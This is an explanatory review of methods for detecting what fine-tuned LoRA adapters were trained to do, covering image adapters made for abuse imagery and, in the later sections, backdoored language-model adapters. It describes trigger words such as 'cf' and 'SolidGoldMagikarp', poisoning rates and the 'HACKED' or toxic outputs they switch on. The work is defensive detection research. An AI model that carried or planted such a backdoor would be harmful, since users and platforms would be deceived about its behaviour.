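# Detecting what a fine-tuned generative adapter was trained to do: reading its weights versus running the adapted model

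## What is an adapter, and what are the two ways to examine one?

An adapter is a small set of trained weight changes that specialises a large image or language model, called the base model, whose own weights stay frozen. It might make an image generator draw one particular character, or make a language model turn plain questions into database queries. Adapters cost little to train and people share them freely. CivitAI, a platform for image models, reports hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). But offenders train adapters to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and an adapter can also carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Platforms that host adapters and users about to load one therefore have reason to ask what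 an adapter was trained to do. An examiner can either analyse the numbers in the adapter file or load the adapter into the base model, run it and observe the output.

Most adapters need examining because their descriptions give little information about what they were trained to do. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected the descriptions and embedded training records of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Only 21% carried a detailed record of how they had been trained, because training programs differ in what they record. One popular program records the optimiser, the learning rate, facts about the image set and the frequency of captions and trigger words. Another, used for 45% of the sample, records little more than the base model, a step count and a single trigger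 word. Models in general are no better documented. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million model pages on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found that over 30% had no documentation and another 28.9% had an empty page or an unfilled template.

Even a full record does not establish what an adapter was trained to do, because the uploader controls the record. Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, Africa and colleagues found only 22 whose settings showed the full combination they associate with a backdoor. Such backdoors may be rare on the platform, or the people who plant them may leave those settings out of the record.

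### The arithmetic of LoRA

Almost every adapter discussed here is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. Each one takes in a vector of numbers x, multiplies it, and passes the product on to the next stage. The vectors that the network computes on the way from input to output are its activations. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a second one to add to it:

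h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

Here h is the layer's output and ΔW is the update matrix. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them back to full width, so the update can change the output in at most r independent directions. An unrestricted update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a rank-8 update needs 16,000 numbers, half in A and half in B. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288. Adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4 shrank the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

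Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base. The method also multiplies the update by a constant, α/r, and the person who loads the adapter can choose a further multiplier. The size of an update therefore depends partly on settings, which matters when a detector relies on size. Anyone who wants a single model can add BA to W₀ and subtract it later.

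A LoRA already isolates what training changed, since BA is the difference between the adapted and base weights. With a fully fine-tuned model, a detector has to subtract the base weights to get that difference. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this subtraction helps when predicting which classes of image a fully fine-tuned network had seen in training. It raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% on one architecture and made practically no difference on another.

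### Which parts of a model an adapter changes

Large language models are mostly transformers, stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between the words of a text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues count four weight matrices in the attention module (the query, key, value and output projections) and two in the MLP, but they adapted only attention matrices. LoRA has since been applied to more of the model, and *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it as putting an update into each linear layer.

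In an image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoiser starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In the original Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that narrows towards a middle block and widens again. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) counts about 860 million parameters in the U-Net and 123 million in the text encoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added cross-attention layers to the U-Net to connect it to the encoded prompt. In these layers, the queries come from the picture in progress and the keys and values come from the prompt, so each region of the picture draws on the relevant words. Newer systems replace the U-Net with a transformer. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use one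 with separate weights for text and for image.

An image LoRA can modify the denoiser, the text encoder or both, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page. The example script in Hugging Face's *LoRA* training guide changes the query, key, value and output projections of the U-Net and makes training the text encoder optional. Uploaded adapters vary more. Among those whose modified layers Africa and colleagues could determine, 64.2% changed attention together with feed-forward or projection layers, 13.1% changed only attention, and 20.5% did not change attention. A detector that reads only attention matrices would therefore have no weights to examine in about a fifth of those files. Training included the text encoder for about half of the adapters with detailed training records, and a detector that reads only the denoiser would miss those changes.

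### Taking an update matrix apart

A matrix with a million entries does not invite inspection. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of very simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Given an input x, it multiplies the component of x along v by σ and adds that much of u to the layer's output. The pieces are ordered by strength, and an update of rank r has at most r of them. The output direction of the strongest piece, u₁, is the leading singular direction, which Africa and colleagues use as a fingerprint of an image adapter's subject.

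The formula also shows why reading an adapter's weights and running the adapted model can give different results. If an input has no component along v₁, the strongest piece has no effect on it, however large σ₁ is. An examiner cannot determine from the matrix alone which inputs the rest of the network will pass to it. Running the model shows this, but only for the model inputs the examiner tries.

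There is a second reason to prefer the decomposition to the raw file. The file holds B and A, and many different pairs give the same ΔW. Double every number in B and halve every number in A, and the product is unchanged. In general, for any invertible r-by-r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

Two files can thus differ in every number and still change the model in exactly the same way. A classifier that reads B and A directly may learn features of the particular factorisation and miss the update. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *W2T* by training adapters on subsets of a celebrity photograph collection and trying to predict each subset's facial attributes from the adapter's weights. Three standard networks that read the raw factors scored between 0.49 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The network proposed in *W2T*, which reads the singular value decomposition, scored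 0.90. An earlier design that handles the ambiguity inside the network also scored 0.90, which suggests that most of the gain comes from removing the ambiguity rather than from the particular network.

Every pair (B, A) with the same product has the same decomposition, except that u and v can flip sign together and are not unique when strengths are equal. The decomposition is also quick to compute. Han and colleagues factor B and A separately and decompose a small r-by-r core, which avoids building the large matrix. This took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for direct decomposition.

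Whole networks have a further redundancy, because reordering a layer's neurons and adjusting the next layer to match changes the weights but not the function. Adapters for a single base model largely avoid this problem, since the frozen weights fix the order. However, a detector trained on adapters for one base model usually does not work on adapters for another with different layers.

### Three things one might want to know

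"What was this adapter trained to do?" can mean several things, and success at one does not imply success at another.

An examiner may want to know the subject of an adapter's training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues count an adapter as positive if its maker fine-tuned it directly on data from the harmful category. This definition depends on the adapter's history, and they acknowledge that it leaves out harm that arises when a user combines two adapters that are each harmless alone.

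Detecting a backdoor is a different task, because a backdoored adapter may behave normally on almost every input, and its ordinary training data may be harmless. Knowing that a backdoor exists also doesn't reveal what it does. Africa and colleagues trained adapters that produced faces of a certain age group only in response to a trigger word. Their classifier was better at distinguishing these adapters from ordinary ones than at identifying which age group the trigger produced.

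The most open-ended task is to find out which behaviours an adapter adds. It matters most for language models, where the possible answers do not form a short list. The examiner then needs a description of the behaviour, because a classifier can only output labels it was given in training, and those will not cover behaviours the platform has not thought of.

### Reading, running and some misleading titles

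A weight-only detector classifies an adapter from its parameters, without running the adapted model. An activation-based detector runs the adapted model on chosen inputs and measures its internal activations. Gaussian probing, Suriyakumar and colleagues' method, does this with random noise as the input. An output-based detector also runs the model, but examines its answers, its images or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Output-based detection cannot be used for CSAM, because in the United States and several other jurisdictions it is illegal even to attempt to generate such images, whatever the purpose.

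The wider field that studies trained weights as data makes a similar distinction in different terms. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, call methods that encode the weights "model-based" and methods that observe a network's responses "model-free". These names are confusing because the "model-free" methods are the ones that run the model. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) is clearer. It says a property of a network can be treated as a function of the network's parameters or of its outputs on a set of inputs, called probes.

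However, a method described as "probing" does not necessarily run the model. Shin and colleagues use the term for multiplying learned vectors, which they call probes, by the weight matrix of a single layer. No input passes through the network, so the method is weight-only. ProbeX, an earlier method they build on, works the same way, but the survey lists it as "model-free".

The opposite confusion, mistaking a method that runs the model for one that only reads its weights, is more serious for anyone choosing a tool. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that harmful specialisation can be detected "from weights alone", but their method takes m samples of noise through T denoising steps of the adapted model, which requires m times T passes through a large network. The phrase correctly describes what the examiner receives (the base model and the adapter, with no training data or generated pictures),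 but not the computation. Similarly, the subtitle of Kahana and colleagues' paper describes model search "from Weights", but their method feeds a fixed set of images through every model and records the responses. A method runs the model if any input goes through the adapted network, and the examiner then needs a working copy of the base model and the hardware to run it.

### How to score a detector

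Researchers train and test detectors on adapter collections, which are sets of adapters whose training data they know. The measure they report most often is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With more than two classes, researchers compute the AUROC for each class against all the others and average the results, and chance is still 0.5. Africa and colleagues mistakenly give 0.33 as the chance level for an AUROC over three age groups, which is the chance level for accuracy. When they shuffled the labels in their seven-class test as a control, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

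AUROC measures how well a detector ranks adapters, without requiring it to choose a class for each one. For balanced accuracy, the detector must name one class for each adapter, and the score is the share it gets right within each class, averaged over the classes. On 957 image adapters with seven kinds of subject, one classifier from Africa and colleagues scored 0.976 by AUROC but only 0.761 by balanced accuracy, probably because it confused similar categories, such as birds and scenes, when it had to choose.

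For a platform, the most important measure of a detector is often its false positive rate, the share of harmless adapters it flags. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Gaussian probing wrongly flagged 4.21% of harmless adapters for one Flux model as CSAM adapters, and under 1% for two Stable Diffusion models. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 harmless adapters and 100 harmful ones, and its detector catches every harmful one. At a false positive rate of 4.21%, the detector also flags 4,210 harmless adapters, so only about one flag in 43 is correct.

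All these figures depend on which adapters the researchers held back for testing. In cross-validation, they divide the collection into equal parts, usually five, train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. This guards against simple memorisation, but not against a detector that recognises the source of the training images, because adapters trained on the same image dataset appear on both sides of the split. Leave-dataset-out testing addresses this by keeping entire datasets out of the detector's training. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, each group drawing on several datasets, and held out one dataset of each type. To do well, the detector has to recognise pornography in general rather than the style of one collection.

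Even testing on a held-out dataset can miss a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without reflecting what the adapter does. In a sample of adapters from CivitAI, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that makers of pornographic adapters tended to use higher ranks (a median of 64 against 32) and higher learning rates. A classifier given only the overall size of the update in each layer did about as well as one given a compressed copy of the weights. Makers' preferences for certain training settings hold across datasets, so holding one out would not expose the shortcut. Researchers can address this by randomly varying rank, learning rate and other settings when building the collection, as both research groups did for the adapters they trained themselves.

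## How can an image adapter's subject be read from its weights?

The simplest way to read adapters is to write out all the numbers in each file as one long list and analyse the lists. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) used a similar method for artistic style in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*. For each of 140 painters, they trained 30 adapters, each on 15 pictures, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same settings and a rank of 16. Each adapter had about six million numbers, and they kept the 2.8 million from the feed-forward layers. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along them. This reduced each adapter to about 150 numbers.

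A clustering algorithm sorted the adapters into 140 groups without using painter labels. On adapters left out of the PCA, the grouping scored 0.965 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match with the true painters and 0 is the score expected from random grouping. Liu and colleagues also represented each adapter by features that six standard image-recognition networks extracted from its training paintings, and the best network scored 0.890. The weights therefore separated the painters better than the paintings did, although the test adapters shared some training pictures with the others. In a retrieval test with no shared pictures, the weights and the original paintings performed about equally well.

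Duszenko and Bielak (2025) tried the same idea with many more adapters in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, but on the easier task of identifying which of ten general classes, such as dogs, cars or fruit, an adapter had learned. They released 100,000 adapters but used at most 50,000 in their own tests. With 1,000 adapters, a small neural network trained on the full lists of 99,648 numbers named the right class 15.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. PCA raised this to 42.2%. Training on the full lists from 50,000 adapters raised accuracy to 93.3%. A classifier with about 100,000 inputs evidently needs many adapters to learn which inputs matter, and no platform is likely to have 50,000 labelled examples of a rare kind of harm.

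Duszenko and Bielak also tried replacing the list with five summary statistics: mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum. Computed over the whole file, these reached 93.2% on the 50,000 adapters, but computing them layer by layer reached only 63.7%. This is hard to believe, because the layer-by-layer version contains nearly everything needed to work out the whole-file version. Someone should repeat the whole-file result before anyone relies on it.

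The two studies also disagree about which layers hold the information. Duszenko and Bielak found it in cross-attention, where the weights of a single value projection gave 97.0% accuracy on their 1,000-adapter set. Liu and colleagues got their worst result from cross-attention, with a clustering score of 0.67 against 0.97 for the feed-forward layers. The captions probably explain much of this difference. Duszenko and Bielak trained every adapter with the prompt "a photo of sks" followed by the class name, so the word the classifier had to predict passed through the cross-attention layers during training. Liu and colleagues used a random token and automatic captions that almost never named the painter, which they offer as one reason for their weak result. The 97.0% accuracy may therefore partly reflect the captions rather than the pictures.

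Another weakness of both collections is that all the adapters within each one have the same rank and training settings. Liu and colleagues write that real adapters would add difficulties, including varying ranks, varying settings and training sets of mixed authorship. Africa and colleagues ran the PCA method unchanged on the rank-16 part of a collection with varying learning rates and optimisers, and its AUROC was only 0.673.

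### The u₁ method

Africa and colleagues take only one direction from each of a few layers. Their procedure has five steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

1. Choose the layers. The detector reads the value projections of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention blocks. Where adapters change different parts of the model, it uses only the cross-attention layers that all of them change.
2. Find the leading left singular vector, u₁, of each update matrix ΔW = BA.
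3. Align the signs, so that each layer's vector has a consistent orientation across adapters.
4. Join the 16 vectors end to end. Five of these layers have outputs of width 320, five of width 640 and six of width 1,280, which makes 12,480 numbers per adapter.
5. Train a logistic regression on adapters with known subjects. This simple classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

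The second step uses the shortcut through a small core matrix. A reduced QR factorisation writes B as Q_B R_B, where the r columns of Q_B are perpendicular and of length one, and R_B is a small r-by-r matrix. Doing the same to the transpose of A gives Q_A R_A. Han and colleagues set out the algebra that follows:

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The program finds the leading left singular vector of the core, the matrix in the brackets, and multiplies it by Q_B, which gives exactly u₁. For a layer with d outputs and k inputs at rank r, the number of operations grows as (d + k)r² + r³, compared with dkr for direct decomposition. With 1,280 outputs, 768 inputs and rank 16, that is roughly half a million operations instead of 16 million.

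Duszenko and Bielak's adapters have rank 1, so B is a single column that points along u₁. This may be one reason raw lists worked for them. At higher ranks, B alone does not determine this direction, so the decomposition is needed.

On other base models the feature has a different length: 83,200 numbers on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and 58,368 on FLUX.1-schnell.

### Why the output direction should reveal the subject

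To draw its subject, an adapter has to respond to some cue in a layer's input and then push the layer's output towards the subject. Africa and colleagues start from the simplest update that does this. With a for the cue, w for the output direction and γ for the strength, it is

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w.

If w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2) and γ = 0.5, the rows of ΔW are (1.5, 3) and (2, 4). The input (1, 2), which matches the cue, produces (7.5, 10), and the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the cue, produces (0, 0). Every output is a multiple of (3, 4). Since w has length 5 and a has length 2.236, the one nonzero singular value is 0.5 × 5 × 2.236 = 5.59, and u₁ is w scaled to length one, which is (0.6, 0.8).

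Multiplying the whole update by four raises the singular value to 22.36 but leaves u₁ at (0.6, 0.8), so the α/r multiplier and the user's strength setting have no effect on the feature. u₁ also stays the same if the adapter responds to a different cue, say (2, −1), even though every number in the matrix changes. Rounding also has little effect. When Africa and colleagues stored the weights at 4-bit precision, the AUROC for recognising age fell from 0.992 to 0.990.

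A real update is messier than this, because training builds it up from many small steps. Each step adds a matrix made from the layer's input at that moment, xₜ, and an error signal on the output side, gₜ. Suppose every error signal contains some amount λₜ of one shared direction w plus a remainder ξₜ. With step size η, the steps add up to

ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E, where a = Σλₜxₜ and E = −ηΣξₜxₜᵀ.

The shared part accumulates along w while the inputs vary, and the remainders collect in E. A standard result on how singular vectors move when a matrix changes then limits the angle θ between u₁ and w:

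sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ − ‖E‖),

where σ is the strength of the shared part, ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and ‖E‖ is smaller than σ. If σ is 5.59, as in the example, and ‖E‖ is 1, the angle is at most 13 degrees. If ‖E‖ is 2.5, the limit is 54 degrees and the guarantee is worth little. So the theory gives a condition under which u₁ should work, namely that one output direction dominates the update, and only experiments can show how often real adapters meet it.

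The same reasoning suggests that the input side should be less informative. After the first training step on B, the update is −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The output direction is still exactly w, but the cue has been multiplied by a random matrix that differs between adapters. Later steps also train A, so this argument applies only to early training, but it is consistent with the results of Africa and colleagues, whose AUROC fell to 0.822 when they used the leading right singular vector, v₁, in place of u₁. The input side is useful in other ways, since in cross-attention it receives the encoded prompt. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses right singular vectors to search for prompts that bring out an adapter's concept.

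### Results on known subjects

The main test uses the 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of these, 300 were trained on faces of children, youths or adults, and 300 were each trained on a single genus from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The rest cover birds, scenes and objects (100 each), textures (47) and land cover (10). The overall AUROC of 0.976 is an average of scores that range from 0.945 for birds to 1.000 for land cover, although the land cover score is based on ten adapters. Detectors trained the same way for the other two base models scored 0.997 on SDXL and 1.000 on FLUX.1-schnell.

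The method also needs few examples. Its AUROC was about 0.87 with three training adapters per category and levelled off near 0.97 at around 80. This is a large practical advantage over the raw lists, though Duszenko and Bielak measured accuracy rather than AUROC, and on different classes, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Africa and colleagues want to find adapters made for CSAM, so age matters most to them. On the 300 face adapters alone, u₁ separated children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. (They attribute this figure to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, in the main text, but to logistic regression in an appendix table.) u₁ also did slightly better than Gaussian probing on age. Other fine distinctions can be much harder to read. Han and colleagues' network scored 0.74 when predicting the attributes of the birds an adapter had learned, compared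 with 0.90 for facial attributes.

Africa and colleagues compared different features on the same 957 adapters, with the same classifier, to find out which part of the update holds the information.

| Feature taken from each layer | AUROC, seven subjects |
|---|---|
| First three left singular vectors | 0.985 |
| u₁ | 0.979 |
| u₁ and v₁ together | 0.977 |
| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
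| Average of ΔW | 0.872 |
| Overall size of ΔW (Frobenius norm) | 0.850 |
| v₁ | 0.822 |

Adding two more directions per layer triples the length of the feature but raises the score by only 0.006, so the first direction holds nearly all of what the classifier can use. Singular values contain no directions, yet 128 of them per adapter score 0.959, only 0.02 below u₁. This may be because some subjects take a larger or more complicated change to learn. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Africa and colleagues' conclusion that the direction of an update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not. A better argument for u₁, shown in the worked example, is that it stays the same when someone changes the size of an update, which takes only a single multiplication.

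The choice of cross-attention matters less than the earlier studies suggest. Reading u₁ from the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, scored 0.937 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and on SDXL the two kinds of attention were practically equal. In a smaller test with 120 adapters and four subjects, feed-forward and projection layers scored 0.998, the same as cross-attention. This suggests that a platform could train a second detector for the fifth of uploaded adapters that don't change the attention layers.

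### Ruling out other explanations

A high score on this benchmark could have causes other than the subject. Training settings are the easiest to rule out. Africa and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser from u₁, and the AUROCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, all close to chance. They had assigned these settings at random, so the settings were already unlikely to provide a shortcut here. The test also shows that u₁ contains little information about them, which is useful on a real platform, where settings do differ with content.

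Africa and colleagues' classifier cannot depend on the class name in the caption, a possibility raised by the doubt about Duszenko and Bielak's prompts. When they trained some adapters with random captions, u₁ recovered the subject with an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.99 with real captions.

A more serious problem is that each of the seven categories comes from its own image dataset, so a detector could do well by recognising the dataset rather than the subject. Adapter weights do carry information about the dataset. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers on compressed copies of adapter weights, and the classifiers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX could distinguish one harmless dataset from another, and one pornographic dataset from another.

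Africa and colleagues checked this with birds, which appear in two of their datasets: a general bird collection and iNaturalist, which includes a genus of woodpeckers. They trained a detector to separate birds from everything else using birds from one source, then tested it on birds from the other. The negatives included other iNaturalist adapters, such as butterflies, so recognising iNaturalist would not have helped. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when training covered both sources. These results support their claim that u₁ encodes the subject, but the drop is considerable. Some of it may come from the narrowness of a single woodpecker genus. The rest suggests that the main reported scores depend partly on the source. The cross-source figures are probably the better guide for a platform, which receives adapters trained on pictures from many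 sources.

This objection largely does not apply to the age test. All 300 adapters were trained on one dataset of synthetic faces, so differences in resolution or composition between datasets cannot explain the 0.993 result. However, the test does not show how well the detector would recognise age in adapters trained on pictures from other sources.

### Unrelated and mixed adapters

Most uploads to a platform are unrelated to the category a detector is meant to identify. A classifier with three age classes still has to divide its probability among child, youth and adult when it receives an adapter for drawing textures. Africa and colleagues applied their age detector to 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. Its highest class probability averaged 0.367, close to the 0.333 that an even split would give, and never exceeded 0.7, their threshold for a confident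 prediction. An SDXL version of the detector also made no confident predictions on 627 adapters.

They then tried 100 adapters of people, with no age labels, and the detector again gave no confident answers. Africa and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the detector doesn't flag every face. But the people in the pictures have ages, so a detector that recognised age in general might have given a confident answer for at least a few of them. The lack of confident answers could mean that it recognises age only in adapters trained on faces like those it learned from. A detector that falls back to chance on unfamiliar adapters will raise few false alarms, but it will also miss the harmful ones among them.

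Finding adapters trained on children requires labelled examples of adapters trained on different age groups, because a detector that only looks for unusual adapters would not reliably find them. Africa and colleagues left out one category at a time and tested whether its adapters stood out from the rest. Texture adapters (0.96) and scene adapters (0.92) did, but detection of age adapters was at chance (0.49).

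The adapter under examination may have been trained on a mixture with different proportions from those examples. Africa and colleagues trained another 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% child, and applied the detector that had seen only unmixed ones. The probability it gave to "child" rose with the share of child faces (rank correlation 0.94) and passed 0.5 at a share of about 55%. An adapter trained on a minority of child pictures would tend to score below 0.5, so a platform that wanted to catch it would have to set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. A small minority can still be detected when the rest of the data is unrelated. In a separate experiment where faces made up only 5 to 10% of such a mixture, u₁ distinguished the mixed adapters from pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

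### Harmless proxies for the real target

All of these adapters are harmless. Africa and colleagues never trained one on CSAM, and the detector learns from proxies, which are lawful subjects that share some property with the real target, mainly apparent age. The reasons are partly ethical, since nobody has to handle abusive images, and partly legal. According to a UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act creates an offence covering AI models optimised to produce CSAM. The section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model. The published text marks the section as prospective, meaning that it had not yet come into force. Once it does, a researcher who trained a harmful adapter to test a detector could commit the offence by training it, even before generating any images.

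Age is an incomplete proxy because it is only half of what defines the target. A harmless adapter for drawing children in picture books should also score high on an age detector. A useful screen has to find the combination of children and sexual content, and none of the adapters that Africa and colleagues trained contains sexual content. The rank-one model predicts that an adapter trained on the combination will have some leading output direction, but it doesn't imply that this direction lies close to the one for ordinary children's faces. Africa and colleagues say that abstention on harmless material does not guarantee that the method generalises to CSAM adapters.

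To test whether a platform could add a second detector for sexual content, Duszenko and Bielak built a collection of 80 adapters trained on explicit material and 80 trained on neutral subjects. They reported 98.1% accuracy from the weights of a single layer, but the test is weak. The explicit pictures were anime and manga drawings while the neutral ones came from ImageNet, a general photograph collection, so the classifier may have learned to tell drawings from photographs. Duszenko and Bielak also picked the best layer during evaluation, with only 32 adapters in the test set, which favours a layer that scored well by chance.

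A better proxy would still leave some gaps. Each benchmark adapter has one subject, but uploaded adapters may combine several, and users may stack or retrain them. Africa and colleagues also left the text encoder out of their tests.

The most direct test would be to run the u₁ method on real CSAM adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues have done similar work through authorised bodies, without handling the underlying images. They tested their own method on 18 harmful adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The UK may open another route, as a government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, describes new powers for ministers to designate AI developers and child protection charities as authorised testers.

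## How do weight-only detectors look for backdoors in language model adapters?

An examiner looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it switches on. This makes the u₁ method hard to apply, because a backdoor can push a layer's output in any direction its maker wants. Most weight-only detectors for language models therefore look for a property that backdoors might share whatever they do, usually narrowness. A rule such as answering "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears is much simpler than a skill such as answering science questions. It may therefore depend on one strong component of the singular value decomposition, whereas ordinary training would spread its effect over many.

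### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It reads the 21st layer of the model and takes the update matrices of the four attention projections (query, key, value and output). From each matrix, with singular values σ₁ to σᵣ in descending order, it computes five statistics:

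- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the update;
- the energy concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the strongest piece's share of the total;
- the spectral entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is highest, at ln r, when all the pieces are equally strong;
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

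For example, one update might have singular values 3, 2, 2 and 1, and another 5, 1, 1 and 1, both adding up to 8. The energy concentration is 3/8 = 0.375 for the first and 5/8 = 0.625 for the second. The entropy is 0.375 × 0.981 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.125 × 2.079 = 1.32 for the first, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39, and 0.625 × 0.470 + 3 × 0.125 × 2.079 = 1.07 for the second. If the narrowness idea is right, backdoored adapters should look more like the second update. Doubling every singular value doubles σ₁ and the Frobenius norm but leaves the concentration and entropy unchanged. Kurtosis doesn't depend on scale either, so the multipliers that make an update's size unreliable don't affect three of the five statistics.

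The detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices, which gives a signature of 20 numbers. It standardises each number, and a logistic regression turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If the scores of the harmless and poisoned adapters in a validation set do not overlap, the threshold is set a quarter of the way up the gap between the two groups. The signature contains no singular vectors, so it gives almost no information about what a backdoor does.

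Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base model, they used 400 harmless adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. They also used 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of these adapters' training data. They trained a separate detector for each base model and tested it on 50 new harmless and 50 new poisoned adapters. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. The first version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and under 2% false positives on 500 adapters for one Llama model.

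The perfect result rests on only 50 harmless adapters. Even with no false alarms among them, the actual false positive rate could be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. The test adapters also closely resemble the training ones. The harmless ones come from four of the eight datasets used for training, and the poisoned ones use the same two triggers at the same poisoning rates. The adapters also seem to change only layer 21, since an appendix describes the other layers as not fine-tuned. If so, the whole backdoor had to fit into the one layer that the detector reads, whereas ordinary adapters usually change many layers.

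The results for individual statistics only partly support the narrowness idea. When each statistic was used alone and averaged over the four projections, the best was energy concentration on Qwen (AUROC 0.832), entropy on Gemma (0.823) and kurtosis on Llama (0.979). A statistic that is higher in poisoned adapters for one model can also be lower for another, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each one in whichever direction worked better. The two measures of size did worst, at 0.57 to 0.65, although *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that norms alone separated its own adapters perfectly.

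In another experiment, they compared the leading singular direction of the Llama adapters' output projection with the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 best-matching tokens. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK", or 21 if none appeared. The average position was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, compared with 21 for harmless adapters. At 1%, this direction, the strongest part of the update, almost never revealed the backdoor's output, yet the detector still made no mistakes. The detector may be responding to a subtler effect of the backdoor, or to some other difference in how the two groups of adapters were made.

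### PEFTGuard and the raw update

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier detector, keeps nearly everything that the 20 numbers leave out. It multiplies out ΔW = BA for the query and value projections of every layer and stacks the resulting matrices. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) For Llama-2-7B, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer reduces the stack by applying small learned filters across it, and further layers classify the adapter. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with averaging, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUROC to 0.742. The evidence of a backdoor therefore seems to lie in local patterns that averaging removes.

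PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters, was built to train and test PEFTGuard. It covers film reviews, news classification, question answering and general instructions, with several base models and variants of LoRA. For reviews and news, the backdoors use four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical style of writing. The instruction adapters produce toxic answers when the input contains the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" or, in a harder set, a sentence that mentions Manchester United. The poisoning rate is always 5%, but the backdoors in the harder set vary in reliability, and some are weak.

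When the training and test adapters had the same configuration, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every dataset and trigger on Llama-2-7B, and it stayed in that range on six other base models. A hundred training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy on the harder instruction dataset. The query, key and value updates each gave 100% accuracy on their own, so the signal was present in all three.

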